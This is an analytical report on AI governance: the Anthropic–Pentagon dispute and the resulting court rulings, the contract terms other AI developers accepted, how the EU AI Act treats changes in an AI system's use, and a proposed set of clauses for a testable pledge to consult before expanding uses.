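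Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that are never updated. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic entirely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

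The first step is weaker than it looks. The California order describes only one refusal in detail, and in that case the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version built for national security users. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The two disputed limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

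Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her opinion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, she argued that "manipulate", read alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", refers to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She said it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

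Both readings have support in the text. "Any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary", which favours the majority's reading. But if openly refusing certain uses counts as manipulation, the law covers almost any supplier whose product has built-in limits. Frazier (2026) criticises the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

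### How both rulings can stand

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, from 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic a risk under that law? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Effect | Ends the first designation and the wider bans | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work on them |

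The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings do not conflict, because they concern different statutes and a company can meet one statute's definition without meeting the other's.

The two rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech, since both courts looked at much the same events. But Lin was also judging Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which are much easier to see as punishment than a decision about the Pentagon's own software. Anthropic says the rulings conflict. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit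 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The terms other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly just accepted "all lawful use" terms for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

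OpenAI published parts of its contract. These parts let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" but set limits that resemble Anthropic's. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment in early March under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies.

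The contract's wording leaves room for expansion. The weapons clause forbids only what other rules, including the Pentagon's own policy, already forbid. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. Outsiders cannot confirm that without the full text. The surveillance clause goes further, but the word "intentionally" seems to leave Americans unprotected when the system collects their data while looking for someone else.

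OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service, and that adding them would require a further modification of the contract. This is a clear trigger for renegotiation, and OpenAI could refuse. But only the supplier and the customer have to agree, and both might gain from the expansion. Neither promised to consult Congress or the public first.

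OpenAI argued that its technical protections made up for looser wording. It would run the models on its own cloud service, keep its safety filters and have its own security-cleared staff involved. If these protections work as described, OpenAI has a way to notice or block a forbidden use, which Anthropic lacked. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei called the reported "safety layer" "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff. He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, and no public evidence settles whether he was right.

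Google followed in April with a classified agreement covering "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information. The agreement reportedly included language that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. That language therefore reflects the parties' expectations more than a limit Google can enforce. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with a wider group of suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

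Some employees of OpenAI and Google, both rivals of Anthropic, filed a brief supporting it in the Washington case.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's case is partly about democracy. The armed forces answer to a president and a Congress that Americans elect, and nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. A company with that power could block something that voters want and the law permits.

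A commander has to know before an operation whether a tool will work, and a force that buys from several developers would have to follow several sets of rules if each set its own limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this practical argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

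Anthropic agreed with much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But he replied that "lawful" is a poor limit where the law has gaps. American agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. When analysts had to read these records themselves, they could follow only a few people at a time. An AI model could use them to profile nearly everyone, without any legislator having voted for the change. Sweden's rules on telephone metadata failed in the same way.

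Officials are also the first to judge what is lawful, sometimes in secret, as they did with the bulk collection of phone records under section 215. A supplier that had agreed to "all lawful uses" would have had no contractual ground to object.

This is a good argument for setting limits by law, but a weaker one for letting suppliers set them. Anthropic could drop its two limits as freely as Google dropped its list of banned applications. A statute would bind every supplier and every later Secretary until Congress changed it.

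Anthropic has a stronger case on autonomous weapons, because its objection there was about the product. A manufacturer can state its product's limits without claiming authority over the customer. In January Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. But a limit based on reliability should loosen as the models improve, and reliability was not his only argument. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

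Neither side's argument about who should set the limits justifies the wider penalties. If elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, they can buy from a supplier that accepts their terms, and Amodei had offered to help them do that. Thayer and Lin disagree about the designation, but both accept that a company may refuse the government.

### What the refusal achieved and what it cost

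The two uses Anthropic ruled out rate as "expansion prevented" for Claude on the outcome scale, though Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The limit lasted because Anthropic could withhold its agreement, a power that the Axon ethics board and most city advisory bodies had no equivalent of.

For the Pentagon's use of AI as a whole, the result is "narrowed" at best. The Pentagon obtained "all lawful uses" from other developers within days, with some restrictions on paper. Anthropic's refusal would not stop the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance, but OpenAI's clause might, if the Pentagon honoured it or OpenAI noticed a breach. Anthropic's refusal may have helped to produce that clause, since OpenAI strengthened its terms while the dispute was in the news, but OpenAI was also responding to its own critics.

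The full cost to Anthropic is hard to measure. Losing the contract would have cost it at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

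Anthropic made that estimate itself, and Lin's injunction stopped most of the measures before anyone could test the estimate. The government pointed to reports that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring. It also kept dealing with Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to use the model.

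The September ruling may prove more costly. It covers only work for the Pentagon, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor may find stopping simpler than proving that it never used Claude for defence work. Other developers can see that refusing a contract term may now cost them far more than the contract. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. A supplier facing that cost and uncertainty has good reason to accept "all lawful uses" before anyone threatens it, and the public might never learn that it had considered refusing.

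## How far does the surveillance record apply to general-purpose AI, and what would a testable pledge look like?

The surveillance record applies most closely to AI that runs where its developer cannot see it, such as on classified networks or on the computers of people who have downloaded the model. It applies less well to models that developers host on their own servers, because they can monitor how customers use a model and end their access. In both settings, a promise to consult before "new uses" is harder to apply than it was for cameras, because a general-purpose model had no particular use to begin with.

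### No original purpose to depart from

An ordinance named the purposes of San Diego's street lights, though loosely, but the developer of a general-purpose model could not list all its uses. Such a model can draft letters, write code and summarise medical notes from the day it goes on sale.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes how a chatbot's use can change gradually. A company buys the chatbot as an assistant for all its staff. The human resources department uses it to summarise documents, including CVs. Some employees then ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience, though people still rank the candidates. The chatbot now plays some part in hiring, although nobody at the company decided that it should.

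AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, make the problem worse. Schnurr points out that an agent connected to a company's systems may start doing sensitive work that no one deployed it to do. For example, an agent told to fill a vacancy by March might begin screening applicants.

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) argues that an agent's reach depends more on its instructions and on the tools and data people connect to it than on how advanced the model is. A small, old model that can change database records has more power to act than the best model with no tools. This suggests looking at connections and permissions instead of purposes, which are much harder to list. But such a list would not reveal the change in the human resources department, because the staff there connected nothing new.

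### What the developer can see and stop

When customers use a hosted model, every request passes through equipment that the developer controls. The developer can refuse a request or close an account, as Microsoft did when it disabled services for Unit 8200. Flock had some of this power but left most decisions to police departments. This difference gives AI pledges an advantage, because a developer may notice a new use that a city council would not have heard about.

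It may also fail to notice. Schnurr doubts that a provider with many customers can monitor everything they do with its model, and thinks even a provider with few customers may see little of how they have built it into their products. The same request to rank 40 people by reliability could come from an employer, a landlord or a police force.

On a classified network, the developer may see none of the customer's requests, as Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon showed. Some commercial contracts also forbid the developer from keeping requests. The developer can still block a request as it arrives, but neither it nor an auditor can search past requests for a pattern. Deletion here removes the evidence that a use has spread, whereas in New Hampshire it protects drivers. The customer still has its own data, and the model is just as capable as before.

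With a downloadable model such as Meta's Llama, the developer has neither requests to read nor an account to close.

### Abilities that arrive by update

Surveillance ordinances rely heavily on purchases to trigger a vote, but AI customers often receive new abilities under existing contracts. Flock's contracts also allow updates, but a new version of a general-purpose model can change the abilities of every product built on it.

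Updating one system can also affect others that nobody has changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates each patient's risk from surgery. Other companies' products use its scores to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The software's maker retrains it on more recent patients and makes it more accurate for the elderly. The other products now receive scores unlike those their makers tested them on, so they may perform worse.

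The same mechanism can restrain expansion. A developer that hosts its model can withdraw an ability from all its customers in a day.

### How the EU AI Act handles a change of use

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes legal duties when the use of an AI system changes, though it requires a new assessment rather than consultation. The Act distinguishes the provider, which puts an AI system on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Most of the duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and policing.

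The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents establish that use. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it meets the EU AI Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment.

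Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess its own employees for promotion, gives it their attendance records and adds video analysis. Schnurr thinks this would probably be a substantial modification. If the retailer only changed the scoring weights and lowered the shortlist cut-off, it would be much less clear whether the modification was substantial.

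Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the Act also treats a deployer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one as the provider, with the provider's duties. A company that builds a CV filter on a general chatbot would become the provider even if it never altered the underlying model. The original provider must supply technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

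Under a separate test, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Using an unchanged model for a new purpose would therefore not count. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of papers and official documents and found that the border between a model and the system around it is often unclear. It describes a Chinese case in which a court held an app's developers responsible for obscene material because components they had added led the model to produce it. A pledge limited to the model would not have covered those components.

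Article 25 sensibly puts the burden on the company that chooses the new use. But Schnurr finds no direct duty on that company to tell the original provider, which may never learn of the change. The company is also the first to judge whether it has changed the purpose, as New York's police were with their "enhancements". Changes planned in the first assessment don't count as substantial, so a provider can avoid later assessments by making the first one broad.

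#### When the rules apply

The rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing (originally 2 August 2026)
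- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027)

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the rules will not apply to a listed system already on the market by December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A police force could therefore buy a system in 2027 and use it unmodified for more than two years before the rules applied.

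The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

#### Why intended purpose fits badly

Intended purpose is a concept from product safety law, and CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* notes that it fits poorly with products like ChatGPT, which have no specific purpose. A regulator can compare a modified lift with the original assessment, but general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment.

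Osmond and Jego call the Act's reliance on a static purpose its "foundational flaw", because an agent works out its own steps towards a goal and its developer cannot foresee them. They add that the division between provider and deployer breaks down when a customer downloads a model and gives it tools and live data. This second criticism goes a little too far, because Article 25 makes that customer the provider if the result is high-risk. That leaves a gap when the customer has greatly increased the system's power to act but the use isn't on the high-risk list.

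The European Commission has tried to make developers more specific about what their systems are for. Under its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents its system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, would be offering a high-risk system. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's advertising promoted them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts more weight on the user, who chooses what to do with a general-purpose system and so may take on the provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Partnership for Democracy expects the final version by the end of 2026 (*Intentionality Unlocked*). The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

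One of the Act's newest rules depends less on a system's purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick, the ban includes systems designed for other things if such images are a foreseeable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. This approach suits a harm that regulators can describe precisely, but a similar rule for "surveillance" would be much harder to write, because the same summary of a person's movements could help find a missing child or a political opponent.

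### Rewriting a vague pledge

Suppose an AI developer promises, "We will consult stakeholders before expanding to new uses." Outsiders could rarely prove that it had broken this promise, because the developer could count its investors as the stakeholders and one phone call as the consultation, and it would decide which uses were new.

The table replaces that sentence with eight clauses. The letters refer to the earlier model of a pledge, where r is the chance that somebody recognises an expansion, c is the chance that consultation comes first, o is the chance that the consulted party objects, and b is the chance that the objection binds the developer.

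| Clause | New wording | Failure it answers | Factor it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "We publish every class of user, data source and tool now in service, and what each class of user may do. Anything else is new." | San Diego's "public safety" could cover almost any police work | r |
| Triggers | "We consult before adding a class of user, a type of data source, a power to act without human approval, a reseller, or a deployment that the auditor cannot inspect." | New York police filed new devices as "enhancements" | r |
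| Who is consulted | "We send the plan to a nine-member panel and publish a summary 60 days before any trial, launch or announcement. We choose three members, and named outside groups choose six." | Axon announced its school drones without asking its board | c and o |
| No agreement | "If a majority objects, we do not go ahead for 12 months. The same rule covers changes to this pledge." | Oakland approved its Flock contract against its commission's advice, and Google replaced its own list of banned uses | b |
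| Public log | "We record each trigger, objection and decision publicly before the use begins." | OpenAI described the removal of "military and warfare" as making its policy clearer | r and c |
| Outside auditor | "An auditor whom the panel chooses checks our contracts, settings and samples of use twice a year, and publishes the findings." | Outsiders searched Mountain View's cameras for over a year before the city noticed | r and c |
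| Remedy | "After a breach we suspend the use within three days, pay a fixed sum to a fund that the panel controls, and let affected customers leave without charge." | Oakland police skipped required audits and kept using plate readers | c and b |
| Expiry date | "Each approved expansion ends after two years unless the panel renews it." | An operator needs only one approval, while opponents have to win every time | o and b, by testing them again at each renewal |

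#### Making the clauses checkable

Ferrario (2026, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*) recommends that providers report a system's purpose in more precise, testable terms. "Police forces: drafting and translation, with no access to criminal records" meets that standard, unlike "public sector productivity", because an auditor can check whether anyone has connected the records. The baseline covers only uses already in service, because otherwise the developer could list every imaginable use on the first day and never have to consult anyone.

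The triggers are events that leave a record, so nobody has to settle whether a product's purpose has changed. Suppose a police force buys the developer's chatbot to draft emails. If the force later connects it to a plate reader database, that is a new data source. If the force lets the chatbot send alerts to patrol cars without an officer's approval, that is a new power to act. If another company wants to package the product for an immigration agency, the developer has a new reseller and perhaps a new class of user.

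An officer who pastes witness statements into the chatbot does not set off any of these triggers. The auditor might find this if the developer keeps a sample of how the chatbot is used. Small updates can also add up to a large change. Ferrario gives the example of hospital software that its provider retrains overnight for about a month while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. The provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates has amounted to a substantial modification, though he warns of the extra burden. The auditor could make the same check by comparing the system with the published baseline instead of last month's version.

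#### Choosing the panel and giving it power

Outside groups choose most of this panel so that, unlike Axon's board, it doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Some of those groups should represent people on whom customers will use the system. Such a panel is more likely to object, but the aim is to raise o only for harmful expansions, since a panel that objected to everything would be as useless as one that never objected.

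The clause on disagreement turns a consultation pledge into an approval requirement, and many developers would refuse to sign it. A weaker version could require the developer to wait six months after an objection and publish a reply. That would probably delay more expansions than it prevented, although developers might abandon some plans during the wait.

Each permission has an expiry date, but the pledge does not, so the use ends if nobody acts. Amazon instead put the date on its moratorium on police face recognition, which meant the restriction would end if nobody acted.

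The developer would pay a fixed sum for each breach, because lawmakers may cut back penalties that multiply, as they did in Illinois. The sum still has to be large enough that the developer can't profit by paying it and going ahead.

#### Where the developer cannot look

Using the invented values for the earlier model's strongest design, the full pledge would stop about 22% of expansions. If a classified network or a ban on keeping records cut r from 0.9 to 0.3, the pledge would stop about 7%. The last trigger therefore requires the developer to consult before accepting terms that would keep the auditor out. A security-cleared auditor could inspect some of these deployments. For the rest, the log could at least record that they exist.

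The developer of a downloadable model has to consult before releasing it. After release, the developer cannot suspend a use or let a permission expire, so a pledge to control later uses would mislead people.

The EU's AI Office could become a useful check on hosted systems. Orrick reports that the omnibus gave the office sole authority to supervise most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and clarified its inspection powers. But the office enforces the Act, and a developer could break its own pledge while still complying with the Act.

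### What the pledge would cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. A developer that planned 12 expansions a year and consulted on them one at a time, for 60 days each, would need almost two years. The panel would have to review several at once, and it could still develop a backlog like San Diego's list of more than 300 technologies. Schnurr, whose paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, warns that too broad a definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems. The warning is reasonable regardless of the companies' interest in it, so the triggers above leave out security fixes and gains in accuracy, though a large enough gain in accuracy can make a new use practical.

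The developer would also lose customers. A buyer in a hurry could go to a rival that had made no such pledge, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms. A legislature could prevent this by imposing the same clauses on every supplier, and a large buyer such as a city could write them into its contracts.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. A public entry about a new class of user could reveal an unreleased product to competitors, and a police customer may have good reasons not to publicise a new method. The log could list types of customer rather than name each one, and the panel could see the details in confidence, as Axon's board did. Residents would then comment on a summary and might not recognise the part that affected them.

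The pledge would delay some good uses. After an earthquake, a charity might want to connect a model to a database of missing people. That would be a new data source, and sixty days would be far too long to wait. An emergency exception could let the charity start at once. A panel would review the use within 14 days, and the use would end automatically if the panel did not approve it. Without that automatic end, a developer could use a crisis to start a use it intended to make permanent.

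The baseline also favours uses that were already under way when the developer signed. A harmful use that began a month earlier would not trigger a review, while a hospital proposing a better one would have to wait. The developer could correct this by putting expiry dates on the original uses as well, but the panel would then have to review the developer's entire business every two years.
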